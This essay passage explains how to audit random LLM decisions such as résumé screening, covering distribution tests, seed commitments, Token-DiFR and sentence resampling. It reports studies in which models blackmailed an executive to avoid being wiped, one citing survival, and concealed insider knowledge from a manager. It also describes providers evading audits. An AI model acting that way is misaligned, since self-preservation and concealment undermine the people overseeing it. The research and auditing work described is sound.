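A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two distributions are the same. With 100 runs of each version, a real rise in rejections from 20 to 30 per cent would go undetected about two times in three. Detecting it four times in five takes about 300 runs of each. An auditor who tries 20 harmless changes at the usual 5 per cent threshold also has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests, but detecting a real effect then takes more runs.

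Rauba and colleagues also tested eight models on advice about heart disease, changing some patient details that should affect the advice and others that shouldn't. When they allowed false alarms on 5 per cent of the irrelevant changes, they detected a shift in the best model's answers for only 23 per cent of the relevant ones. The models may have ignored important facts, or the samples may have been too small to reveal a response. An auditor who gets a result like this should collect more runs before concluding that the model ignored the facts.

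### Checking that the system is still the same

If an applicant complains in December about a decision made in March, a new distribution audit is informative only if the system hasn't changed since. The provider may have altered the model without telling the employer, for example by training it further or by storing its numbers at lower precision to save money (quantisation).

*Model equality testing* compares answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, line up pairs of answers and count the positions where they match. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the two distributions probably differ. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected alterations such as quantisation with a median probability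 of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that eleven differed from the versions Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

A dishonest provider might notice the repeated prompts and send them to the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by using ordinary user questions and sending each only once. For each of 100 questions, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy. The auditor scores every answer by how unusual its wording is for the trusted copy, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the others. If the distributions are the same, that answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. Ranks that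 bunch together are evidence that the distributions differ.

This test was good at detecting hidden instructions telling a model to ignore its safety rules. It couldn't reliably detect mild quantisation in two of the three models Zhu and colleagues tried, and neither could the other methods they compared. The auditor has to be able to run a trusted copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as GPT-6.

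Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid that requirement by exploiting how poorly models choose at random. Their five prompts ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model has its own favourites, so the auditor can compare 50 answers to each prompt with a stored record of answers from the official service. For four models they examined closely, the 250 requests cost less than five cents and gave the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time. A reseller could still recognise the prompts and treat them differently.

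These tests can also flag differences that wouldn't matter to any applicant. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao's test flagged one service every time because the service's answers lacked a leading space. Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings could trigger their test even when the model was the same. An auditor who finds a difference should measure the applicant's chances again before concluding that they have changed. The employer can make this easier by running a few standard applications many times whenever it adopts a new model and keeping the answers for comparison.

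### What one answer shows about a model

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether a system's false answer shows that its model favoured the falsehood. The study used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model received a 20-line equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions that the log settled, such as whether more than four entries recorded something being taken offline. Shkolnikov read each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" before sampling an answer.

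The sampling settings often removed the false answer. It remained possible in 123 of 480 test situations for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those situations, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Someone who read only the transcript might conclude that the model preferred to mislead, when sampling had picked the less likely answer. When Shkolnikov let a random selector outside the model choose between the two answers, it chose the false one about 53 per cent of the time, although the model gave the true answer a higher probability in most situations.

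The one-in-five figure excludes situations where a false answer was impossible. If it holds for each model separately, the rate across all 480 situations was about 5 per cent for Gemma and 1 per cent for Qwen.

If the true answer has a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.2, repeated runs would correct the mistake about which answer the model favours. But they measure the model and the sampling settings together. If a cut-off removes the false answer, no number of runs will show that the model gave it some probability, and a later change of settings could bring it back. An auditor also couldn't tell from a false-answer rate of 53 per cent that the errors came from a selector outside the model. The applicant cares mainly about the combined system, because it produces the decision, but an engineer correcting the errors also needs the model's own probabilities. Even those don't reveal a motive,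 since a model that gives the false answer a higher probability may have miscounted the entries.

### A coin and a surname

Suppose two employers each accept half of their applicants. One tosses a fair coin for each applicant, so Adams and Young each have an even chance. The other accepts the half whose surnames come first alphabetically, so Adams is certain to get in and Young is certain not to.

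An auditor who looks only at overall rates can't tell these employers apart, so the decision distribution has to describe a single case. Running Adams's application ten times would almost certainly reveal the difference. The surname rule gives the same answer every time, while ten flips of a fair coin all match only about once in 500 tries.

A system that accepts every qualified applicant and rejects everyone else is as steady as one that decides by surname, so a steady answer isn't necessarily a fault. To detect the surname rule, the auditor has to change the surname and keep the rest of the application the same. The coin passes that test, but it would be a terrible way to choose between a qualified surgeon and an unqualified one, so the auditor also has to compare each applicant's chance of acceptance with what the criteria require.

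A third employer might turn each applicant's name into a seed and use it to simulate a coin toss. Across many applicants, the results would look like those of the fair coin. But Adams would get the same result on every run, and a different spelling of the name might reverse it. An audit that uses repeated runs would therefore group this employer with the one that uses surnames. That seems right because the procedure could never have given Adams a different answer, even though it doesn't favour any part of the alphabet.

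### When rewording the question changes the odds

The probabilities for a single applicant can also depend on how the employer words the prompt. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rephrase each task in five ways, and found that some agents were much more sensitive to the wording than others. This sensitivity is surprising because most of the agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond.

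Shkolnikov found an especially large effect of wording in a simulated stock-trading scenario. The model had received inside information, and a manager asked whether it had known about a merger in advance. Shkolnikov measured how much more the model favoured concealment when the manager didn't already know the truth. For Gemma, the increase was 59 percentage points with positively framed questions and 8 with negatively framed ones. For Qwen, the figures were 25 and 1. A researcher who used only one kind of question could have reported a large effect or almost none, depending on the framing.

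Even if the probability of rejection varies with the wording of the prompt, an applicant had a definite chance of rejection under the prompt the employer used. The auditor should measure that chance first and then try other wordings that the employer accepts as equivalent. If one wording gives a 10 per cent chance of rejection and another gives 50 per cent, the auditor should report both figures rather than the average of 30 per cent, because a choice of words unrelated to the applicant has made rejection five times as likely. An employer who edits the prompt halfway through a hiring round may also give equally qualified applicants very different chances.

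### When the employer draws again

Even if the system has acceptable probabilities under every wording, the employer may not use it as described. Suppose a manager secretly reruns every application that doesn't get "reject" the first time and keeps the second answer. An applicant with a 20 per cent chance of rejection on each run now has a 36 per cent chance overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), but an auditor who tests the software will still measure 20 per cent.

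The employer's records might reveal the practice if it is common, because about 360 of every 1,000 such applicants would be rejected when the software should reject about 200. But if the manager does this to only one applicant, the records will show no pattern. Gao and Zhu's tests wouldn't help either, because they check answers against a distribution without using the seed, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. To detect a single secret redraw, an auditor needs evidence about the draw itself.

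## Auditing the single draw

A manager who secretly reruns one application until it gives the desired result can show an auditor a result that the system really produced. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, warn that random procedures easily escape accountability because every possible outcome fits the design. Computers make the problem worse because they can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes, while an official drawing numbered balls from a drum could try only a few draws an hour.

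Kroll and colleagues want an auditor to ask why the procedure uses chance, because the answer determines what to check. If the purpose is to divide something scarce fairly, the operator must be unable to predict or control the result and must be bound by the first result.

### A lottery that favoured early applicants

Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which each year offers permanent residence to 50,000 people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. Software puts the applicants from each region in a random order, and officials take people from the top of each list.

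In November 2010, State Department managers stopped using the commercial program that had randomly ordered Diversity Visa applicants for years and asked a contractor to write a new one. The *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (State Department Office of Inspector General, 2011) describes how a coding error made the new program's order non-random, so that 98 per cent of the people selected had applied on the first two days. If applications had arrived evenly over a month, those days would have supplied about 7 per cent. The contractor had tested only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total was correct, and the faulty program passed both tests.

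The State Department cancelled the results and drew again from the original entries. It explained in its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) that the selection had not been fair and random. According to IEEE Spectrum's *US State Department Diversity Lottery Fiasco Root Causes Explained*, about 22,000 people lost places they thought they had won, and some of them sued without success.

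The fault was obvious across thousands of results, but an auditor could not have found it by examining a single winner's selection. Replaying the draw with the same program would have repeated the error, so the auditor would have needed a separate program written from the published rule. Even a replay may have been impossible. Kroll and colleagues report that the software appeared to take its random numbers from the operating system, which would supply different ones next time.

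Both winners and losers have an interest in proving that the draw was honest. Some applicants suspect the US government of favouring certain people, and a winner may face reprisals at home from people who see the visa as evidence of secret collaboration.

### Why a logged seed is not enough

If the lottery had recorded a seed, anyone with the software and the entries could have repeated the draw. But whoever ran it could still have chosen the seed. Suppose an employer wants to reject an applicant whose chance of rejection is 0.2. The chance of getting at least one rejection in n secret draws is

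1 − 0.8ⁿ

This is 67 per cent with five draws, 89 per cent with ten, and almost 99 per cent with twenty. The employer then logs only the seed that gave the rejection, and an auditor who replays it gets exactly the recorded result.

Fixing the seed in advance doesn't solve the problem if the employer can choose which random number goes to which applicant. Suppose one seed generates a series of numbers, and each application uses the next number in the series. An employer who knows the seed can work out the coming numbers and move an application to a place in the queue where it will be rejected. With ten places to choose from, there is again an 89 per cent chance that at least one will lead to rejection. Kroll and colleagues call this shopping for random values.

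Someone can also cheat just by knowing the numbers in advance. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of the association that ran the US lottery game Hot Lotto, who installed software on the computer that made the draws and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. They also point out that a log is an ordinary computer file, so a person with access can rewrite it later.

### Fixing everything before the number arrives

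The remedy is to make the employer settle everything under its control before part of the random number exists. To do this, the employer publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code calculated from a secret number. The code doesn't reveal the number, but when the employer later discloses the number, anyone can check that it matches the code. Finding a different number that also matches would take an impractical amount of computing.

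The procedure for the screening system could then run as follows:

1. The employer publishes or commits to the complete rule, including the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the way a seed leads to a decision.
2. It fixes the list of applications, the exact text of each, and an identifier for each applicant that it can't change later.
3. It picks a long secret number and publishes a commitment to it.
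4. It names a public random number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of next Saturday's state lottery.
5. When that number arrives, a program combines it with the secret number and each applicant's identifier to make a separate seed for each application.
6. The employer runs each application once and then reveals the secret number. An auditor checks it against the commitment, recalculates the seeds and repeats the draws.

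A version with single digits shows why this works. Let 0 to 4 mean "interview", 5 to 7 "hold", and 8 or 9 "reject". The result is the last digit of the sum of the employer's secret digit and a public digit. Suppose the employer commits to 7 and the public digit turns out to be 1. The sum is 8, so the applicant is rejected. Whichever digit the employer had picked, the public digit was equally likely to produce any of the ten results, so the employer would have gained nothing by trying out secret digits beforehand. A real system uses long numbers and scrambles them together, so that one applicant's result doesn't help anyone predict the next.

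Without the public number, the employer could try many secrets and commit to one that gives the results it wants. Getting ten particular people rejected, if each has a 0.2 chance of rejection, would take about 9.8 million tries on average. That is feasible for the one-word system because each try takes only a few calculations once the employer knows the probabilities.

The secret number matters when people shouldn't be able to work out the result before the operator acts on it. Princeton CITP's blog post *Accountable Algorithms* gives the example of an airport that searches 5 per cent of passengers at random. A passenger who could calculate the selection in advance would know when to carry something forbidden. The airport can still let passengers verify afterwards that their selection was random.

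The public number has to come from a source that people trust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes fresh random data every few minutes, which would let an employer process applications in frequent batches. Kroll and colleagues note that some people distrust this source because NIST once standardised a random number generator in which the National Security Agency very likely had a back door. They suggest mixing several sources. Applicants could even write their own number on the form, provided the employer has already committed to its secret. The mixture is unpredictable as long as at least one source is random and whoever controls the others must fix their numbers without knowing the random one.

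An employer could still cheat by committing to five numbers in five places and later opening whichever one suits it. The commitment therefore has to go in one agreed place, such as an official register. If the employer refuses to open it, Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the employer and assume the worst about the missing contents.

Genuine mistakes are a harder problem. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, which describes a similar procedure, rules out any correction once the random number is known, because someone who had noticed an error earlier could wait for the result before deciding whether to mention it. This is a good rule for small errors, since almost any long list contains one and the operator could use it as an excuse to draw again. It would be too strict for the visa lottery, where the first draw hadn't followed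 the law. A sensible compromise is to publish in advance which faults will cancel a draw and who will decide.

### Proving a draw without publishing the list

People who apply for a visa may not want anyone to know it, so the State Department can't publish the entries for outsiders to check. Kroll and colleagues propose that it publish commitments to its software and to all the entries. It would then add a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof would show that the committed software, applied to the committed entries and the seed, gives the announced results. If someone challenged the results, a court could order the department to open the commitments.

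Educated Guesswork looks at the same difficulty in choosing taxpayers for intensive inspections. James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former FBI leaders whom Donald Trump disliked, were both selected for an inspection that only about one taxpayer in 20,000 to 30,000 received. The selection process was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether this was a coincidence.

If a tax authority replaces each name and social security number on its list with a scrambled code from a public formula, anyone who knows a person's name can scramble it with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers and look for a match. Adding a different secret to each entry prevents this, but it also lets the authority enter Alice a thousand times under different codes without anyone seeing that they all stand for her.

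A *verifiable random function* solves both problems. The authority holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, such as Alice's identity, the authority uses the secret key to compute one random-looking output and a proof that it is correct. Outsiders can't calculate the output, but they can check it using the proof and the public key. Since each identity has only one valid output, Alice can't appear on the list a thousand times.

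The employer could use such a function in place of the secret number. It would publish the public key before the public random number arrives, then calculate each applicant's seed from their identifier and that number. Each applicant would get a proof for their own seed and learn nothing about anyone else's.

These methods can't easily show that the list is complete. The tax authority could leave a friend off it, or select the friend and then never inspect them. Kroll and colleagues warn that an official in the visa lottery could do the opposite, adding invented entries and giving any winning ones to favoured people. An auditor has to compare the list with independent records, such as the receipts applicants got when they applied.

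### Draws that the parties can make themselves

Brazil's Supreme Court uses a computer program to assign cases to judges and has refused requests to publish the details. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method in which the opposing sides together produce the random number that selects the judge, so no one has to trust a program like this.

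Suppose there are five judges, numbered 0 to 4, and four parties to the draw. Each party picks a number from 0 to 4 and publishes a signed commitment to it. When all the commitments are in, the parties reveal their numbers. If these are 4, 3, 0 and 4, the total is 11. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so judge 1 gets the case. If even one party picked at random and kept the number secret, every judge had the same chance, whatever the other three agreed among themselves. (Each commitment also includes a long random number, because otherwise anyone could find the choice by trying all five possibilities.)

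The same method works with unequal odds. If four judges should have chances of 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3, the court gives them two, three, three and four places on a list of twelve. The draw then picks a place on the list.

The last party to reveal a number can work out the result first, and may refuse to go on if it dislikes that result. Silva and colleagues point out that everybody will know who refused, and that the others can restart without that party. But a restart gives the refuser the second chance at a favourable judge that it wanted. The procedure needs either a penalty severe enough to deter refusal, or a rule that the first draw stands, using a substitute number that the refuser had committed to in advance and left with someone else.

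Citizens' assemblies have a simpler way to let the public check a draw. An assembly usually has to match the population in age, gender and other respects, so organisers can't choose members purely at random. They use software to find a suitable group, and people watching can't verify that any particular volunteer had a chance. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, by Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, studies a method that organisers tried in Michigan in 2020. The software draws up 1,000 suitable groups, numbered 000 to 999, and the organisers publish an anonymised list of who is in each. They then choose a group by drawing its three digits with lottery balls in front of an audience.

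The method makes both the distribution and the draw easy to check. A volunteer who appears in 120 of the 1,000 groups can see that their chance of being selected is 12 per cent, without knowing any probability theory, and can watch the draw. Restricting the choice to 1,000 groups could have made the chances less equal, but in 11 real cases Flanigan and colleagues found lists that preserved the volunteers' chances almost exactly.

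### Checking a language model's draws

An auditor can recompute a lottery exactly from its seed, but rounding differences can prevent an exact replay of a language model's computation. A zero-knowledge proof would make a replay unnecessary, but producing one for a language model is extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 500-token chain of thought would take about 15 days.

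Token-DiFR, a faster method published in November 2025, measures how far a provider's tokens depart from those a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. The auditor feeds the trusted copy the prompt and the provider's whole answer, then reads the model's scores at each position. The copy scores each position based on the provider's own preceding text, so one mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished text this way is typically three to five times faster than generating a new one.

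The method relies on the selection rule that adds random noise to every token's score and picks the highest total. For token i with score zᵢ, the auditor uses the seed to recreate the noise gᵢ and calculates

sᵢ = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T is the temperature. The token with the highest total is the one the auditor expects. If the provider claims to have drawn token c, its shortfall is

δ = (highest total) − s꜀

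A shortfall of zero means the claimed token is the expected one. The shortfall is infinite if trimming should have removed the claimed token, so Karvonen and colleagues cap it to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average.

In the one-word screening system, the scores for "interview", "hold" and "reject" are 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.20, 0.37 and 1.50. The totals are 1.81, 1.47 and 2.19, so the auditor expects "reject". If the employer recorded "hold", its total is 0.72 below the highest. Rounding could explain a mismatch between nearly equal totals, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. When provider and auditor used the same set-up to run Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, only about one token in a thousand fell short by more than 0.12.

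More than 98 per cent of tokens usually match in an honest run, but a high match rate alone is weak evidence of honesty. With the wrong seed, between 76 and 85 per cent of tokens still matched, because at many points one token is almost certain regardless of the noise. The size of the shortfalls is more informative. For Llama, the average shortfall was below 0.01 with the right seed and 0.51 with the wrong one.

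Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a provider that stores the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a batch of text from the altered model gets a worse score than an honest batch. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR scored above 0.999. A milder change, compressing only the model's working memory of the text so far, generally took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

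The results were weaker when the auditor had to accept answers from several types of hardware as honest. In that case, Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B model, even with 10,000 tokens. Different software had a larger effect than different chips. With identical set-ups, 99.9 per cent of this model's tokens matched, but only about 95 per cent did when the provider used another common software package. This is another reason to record the hardware and software behind each decision.

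An average over many tokens can also miss a change to one decision. If changing one word in a 500-token text creates a shortfall of 0.72, the average rises by less than 0.002. For comparison, 4-bit compression raised Llama's average to 0.04. An auditor investigating an individual complaint should separately check the token that states the decision and any unusually large shortfall in the reasoning before it.

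Token-DiFR doesn't detect an employer who tried many seeds and kept one, because every token will match the seed the employer kept. The auditor therefore also needs the commitments and public randomness.

### Changes that other tests miss

A provider can sometimes fool a test that ignores the seed. A simple test of this kind averages −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the trusted model gives each one. Compressing a model tends to raise this average, because the compressed model more often picks tokens that are unlikely under the trusted model. But the provider can lower the temperature, which favours likely tokens and brings the average back down.

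Karvonen and colleagues tried this trick on Qwen3-8B. The average −log p was 0.38 in honest runs and 0.40 after 4-bit compression. When they also cut the temperature from 1.0 to 0.89, it fell to 0.37, close to the honest figure. But the average shortfall under Token-DiFR rose from almost zero to 0.05 with compression alone and 0.06 with both changes. Lowering the temperature made the change slightly easier to detect, because the provider was now combining the scores and the noise in the wrong proportions. In a similar test on Llama, detectors based on −log p did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

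This trick might not work against the more elaborate comparisons of distributions by Gao's and Zhu's teams; Karvonen and colleagues didn't try it on those. But any test that ignores the seed makes it easier for a dishonest provider to cheat.

An auditor can also check the model's internal calculations. As a model processes each token, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. In Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider compresses these into a short fingerprint and sends it with the text. The auditor runs the text through a trusted copy of the model and compares fingerprints. The method needs no seed, and it detected 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens.

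A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but the model may not have written it. An employer could type a rejection by hand, run it through the genuine model and get matching fingerprints. The check is still useful against a provider that wants to cut costs, because producing the right fingerprints requires running the full model. But it doesn't protect an applicant from someone who wants a particular answer. For that, the auditor also has to check how the tokens were selected.

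### A fault in the sampler

The 2025 bug in Anthropic's service that blocked the most likely tokens also put obvious syntax errors into code. Fingerprints would probably have missed it, because the service could select the wrong token even after the model had calculated its scores correctly.

A seeded check is well suited to catching such a fault. Suppose the fault affected every decision in the one-word screening system, where "interview" is the likeliest answer. The auditor would expect "interview" in half the runs, but the faulty system would never return it, so the chance of seeing no mismatch in five runs would be about 3 per cent. A person reading the same five answers would see a mixture of "hold" and "reject", which could easily be bad luck.

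Occasional faults are harder to find. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that ignored the model's scores one time in a hundred and picked evenly between the two most likely tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, they couldn't detect the fault from the average shortfall, but they detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens when they counted only the very largest shortfalls. A provider looking for different kinds of faults should therefore run several versions of the test.

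Anthropic could run such checks on its own service, but its customers couldn't, because the auditor needs a copy of the model. Customers of companies that serve openly available models can already do a limited check without a seed, by setting the temperature to zero and testing whether the service always picks the top-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five commercial services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to what the company advertised. Those from Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, probably in large part because these services used an older prompt format. A large difference therefore shows that a service isn't running the auditor's exact set-up, which may be harmless. A dishonest provider could also pass this check by running the proper model only when the temperature is zero.

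An employer who uses a closed model could adapt the citizens' assembly method. It could run an application 100 times, save and number the answers, commit to the list, and let a public draw pick one. If 20 of the saved answers are rejections, the applicant's chance of rejection is exactly 20 per cent, and nobody has to replay the model. This costs 100 times as much as a single run, and the employer could still discard answers it disliked while making the list, but the applicant could see the resulting odds.

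### An honest draw with the wrong odds

A draw audit would take the odds in such a list as given, even if they were terrible. Kroll and colleagues similarly point out that procedural regularity, their term for an organisation announcing its rules and applying them consistently, doesn't guarantee that the rules are good.

An audit of a draw can show that nobody chose the random numbers or departed from the rule. The visa lottery needed this kind of proof, and so does an applicant who suspects that a draw was secretly rerun.

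Even a physical draw that nobody has tampered with can have the wrong odds. In 1969, the United States held a lottery of birthdays to decide which young men to draft into the army. Kroll and colleagues cite it as a case where the source of randomness was at fault. Statisticians later compared the results for the whole year with what a fair lottery should produce, and found that birthdays in some parts of the year had come up disproportionately often. Checking that officials had read out each date correctly would not have uncovered the problem.

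## Finding which random step changed the outcome

A draw audit can confirm every random number behind a rejection without showing which ones affected more than the wording. An applicant who asks which step lost them the interview might want to know how redrawing that step would change their chances, or what would have happened on this run, with the same random numbers, if something had been different. An auditor can estimate the change in chances by running the system many more times. To say what would have happened on this run, the auditor also needs the selection rule.

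### Redrawing one sentence

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how a sentence affects the model's decision by resampling from the point where it appears. They keep the text before it, have the model write the rest again 100 times, and compare the decisions with those from runs that keep the sentence. Some new runs make the same point in other words, so they use a program to score how similar each replacement is to the original sentence and count only the runs where it is clearly different.

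Suppose the rejected applicant's run opened with the employment gap, and runs that open this way have a 35 per cent chance of ending in rejection. If an auditor redraws the opening many times, 40 per cent of the new runs will start with the gap again, and the rejection rate across all the new runs will be 20 per cent. Excluding the runs that start with the gap leaves those that open with the applicant's experience, which have a rejection rate of 10 per cent.

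A sentence's *importance* is the distance between the two distributions. If pₖ is the probability of outcome k when the sentence stays, and qₖ is its probability when a different sentence takes its place,

importance = Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. (Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) It is zero when the sentence makes no difference. With the gap opening, the chances of "interview", "hold" and "reject" are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35, and with the other opening they are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the importance is about 0.59. By comparison, a replacement that moved an even chance to 53 per cent would score only about 0.002. The measure doesn't show which outcome became more likely, so an applicant with a contrastive question needs the probabilities themselves.

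### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence may have little effect if the model makes the same point two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore search the new text for the closest match to the deleted sentence. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and resample, repeating this until no close match appears. The number of rounds in which an idea keeps reappearing is its *resilience*. They then recalculate importance using only runs in which the idea never reappears.

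Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a blackmail scenario from Anthropic's research. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that an executive called Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models. The reasoning often included statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like an obvious motive.

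Those statements had almost no effect. They had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and removing them completely gave an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat to expose the affair, mattered more. The simpler measure had rated all the categories about equally.

The method partly explains the high score for planning sentences. After deleting a plan to threaten Kyle, it keeps only runs that never mention threatening him again. Those runs are unlikely to end with a threat, so the deleted plan looks influential. The survival statements looked unimportant even with this filter, which makes that result more convincing. But Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and don't rule out self-preservation, because a model might have a goal that it never writes down. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an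 earlier study of reasoning on problems with correct answers, also found that sentences about planning or uncertainty had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

### Sentences that someone else wrote

Editing the reasoning by hand would take less compute. An auditor could insert "But is that fair?" before the decision and see whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues tried this in the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing scenario, using sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some sentences were written by people, some by other models, and some by the same model in a different context. For comparison, they let the model write many possible next sentences and kept one with the intended meaning.

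The borrowed and handwritten sentences mostly had effects close to zero. Sentences the model had sampled for that position had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail. In the blackmail runs, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after about a quarter of the outside sentences, but after only 11 per cent of its own. In one case, the outside sentence "But I'm not sure" was inserted in the middle of a plan, and the model went back to sorting emails.

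In mathematics, by contrast, the model ignored 32 per cent of its own sampled sentences and only 9 per cent of the handwritten ones, perhaps because a correction to a calculation makes sense wherever it comes from. Models can also notice an insertion and recover from it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the reasoning of nine models with wrong steps, invented facts and random characters. The models usually still reached the right answer, although some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. An auditor who inserts a sentence and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the idea is irrelevant to the decision.

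### What moved the decision on a résumé

Macar and colleagues also studied a screening task much like the applicant's. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and answered yes or no to offering an interview. The résumés had names typical of Black or White women or men. The researchers found eight prompts on which the model's answer varied, with an average "yes" rate of 46.3 per cent. Because they chose these prompts for their variability, that figure doesn't describe the model's decisions in general.

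For each résumé and type of name, they generated 500 chains of thought and resampled once from every sentence. One run is weak evidence of a single sentence's effect, so they grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the "yes" rate across each group. This takes one rerun per sentence instead of 100. It measures the usual effect of a type of remark, but not the effect of a particular remark in one applicant's case.

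The remark that raised the "yes" rate most was often a reminder that "the question is whether he should be interviewed", which added as much as 7.5 percentage points. The point of this remark was apparently that a candidate needs less to get an interview than to get the job. For one candidate, noting that he was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points. Some remarks that a candidate was too senior also lowered the rate, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised it for several résumés. Perhaps the preceding text had already lowered the rate, and the "maybe" weakened that effect.

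The timing matters because the method compares the chances of each outcome just before a sentence with those just after it. When a chain of thought contains "Therefore, the answer is no", the final answer is "no" 99 per cent of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect of its own because the earlier text has already made that answer almost certain. An auditor who looked only for sentences that often accompany rejections would rank this sentence first.

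The candidates' names also influenced which remarks appeared. Remarks that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to be more favourable, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, differences in the remarks accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between those groups. The model's reasoning almost never mentions ethnicity or gender, so a reader of one transcript would see only ordinary comments about skills and seniority.

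Sometimes no single step is responsible for the outcome, and an auditor who names one would be wrong. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 runs in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, copied more and more of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish each time. The share of completions that gave the professor's answer usually rose gradually with the amount of copied text.

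### Forks, false forks and the cost of finding them

Other runs do have a turning point, which can be a single token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a *forking token* if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. At each token position in GPT-3.5's answers, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5 per cent and generated 30 continuations from each.

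In one question, the model had to identify an actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, when the model began to write "Mia Sara", and from then on it was almost certain to give that wrong answer. Some forks were much stranger, such as one in a problem about electricity costs, where the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket and $504 if it wrote "by" at the same point. At least one abrupt change appeared in 63 per cent of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43 per cent of answers to a general knowledge test, and none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle.

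Many apparent forks are only sampling noise. Suppose an applicant's chance of an interview stays at exactly 50 per cent through 200 sentences of reasoning, and an auditor estimates it from 100 runs at each sentence. Neighbouring estimates will differ by about 6 percentage points on average, and the largest difference will probably be around 20 points. An auditor who reports the biggest jump as the decisive step will therefore name one even when there is none. To guard against this, the auditor can rerun the few largest jumps with fresh random numbers and report only those that persist.

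In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found that the noise disappeared when they took 1,000 samples at every token, leaving estimated chances that were smooth apart from sharp changes at a few forks. They therefore built a statistical model that detects sharp changes and averages the estimates between them. This cut the sampling needed by a factor of about four without making forks harder to identify, though at the largest forks the smoothed estimates were slightly less accurate than the raw counts. Testing only every 16th token also reduced sampling, but it largely missed the forks. Their tests covered multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, so the reduction in sampling may differ for longer reasoning.

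The analysis still uses many tokens. The 2024 study used about a million, or $2 worth, to analyse one answer. If a chain of thought has 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences, rerunning it 100 times from every sentence generates about 2.5 million tokens. Auditors can use fewer if the decision settles early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often move to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that the later steps leave its probability unchanged. An auditor could first test a few widely spaced points to find where the answer becomes stable, then concentrate on the text before that. Macar and colleagues think their method suits investigations after the event better than live monitoring. The method also requires a service that reveals the reasoning and lets the auditor restart the model partway through.

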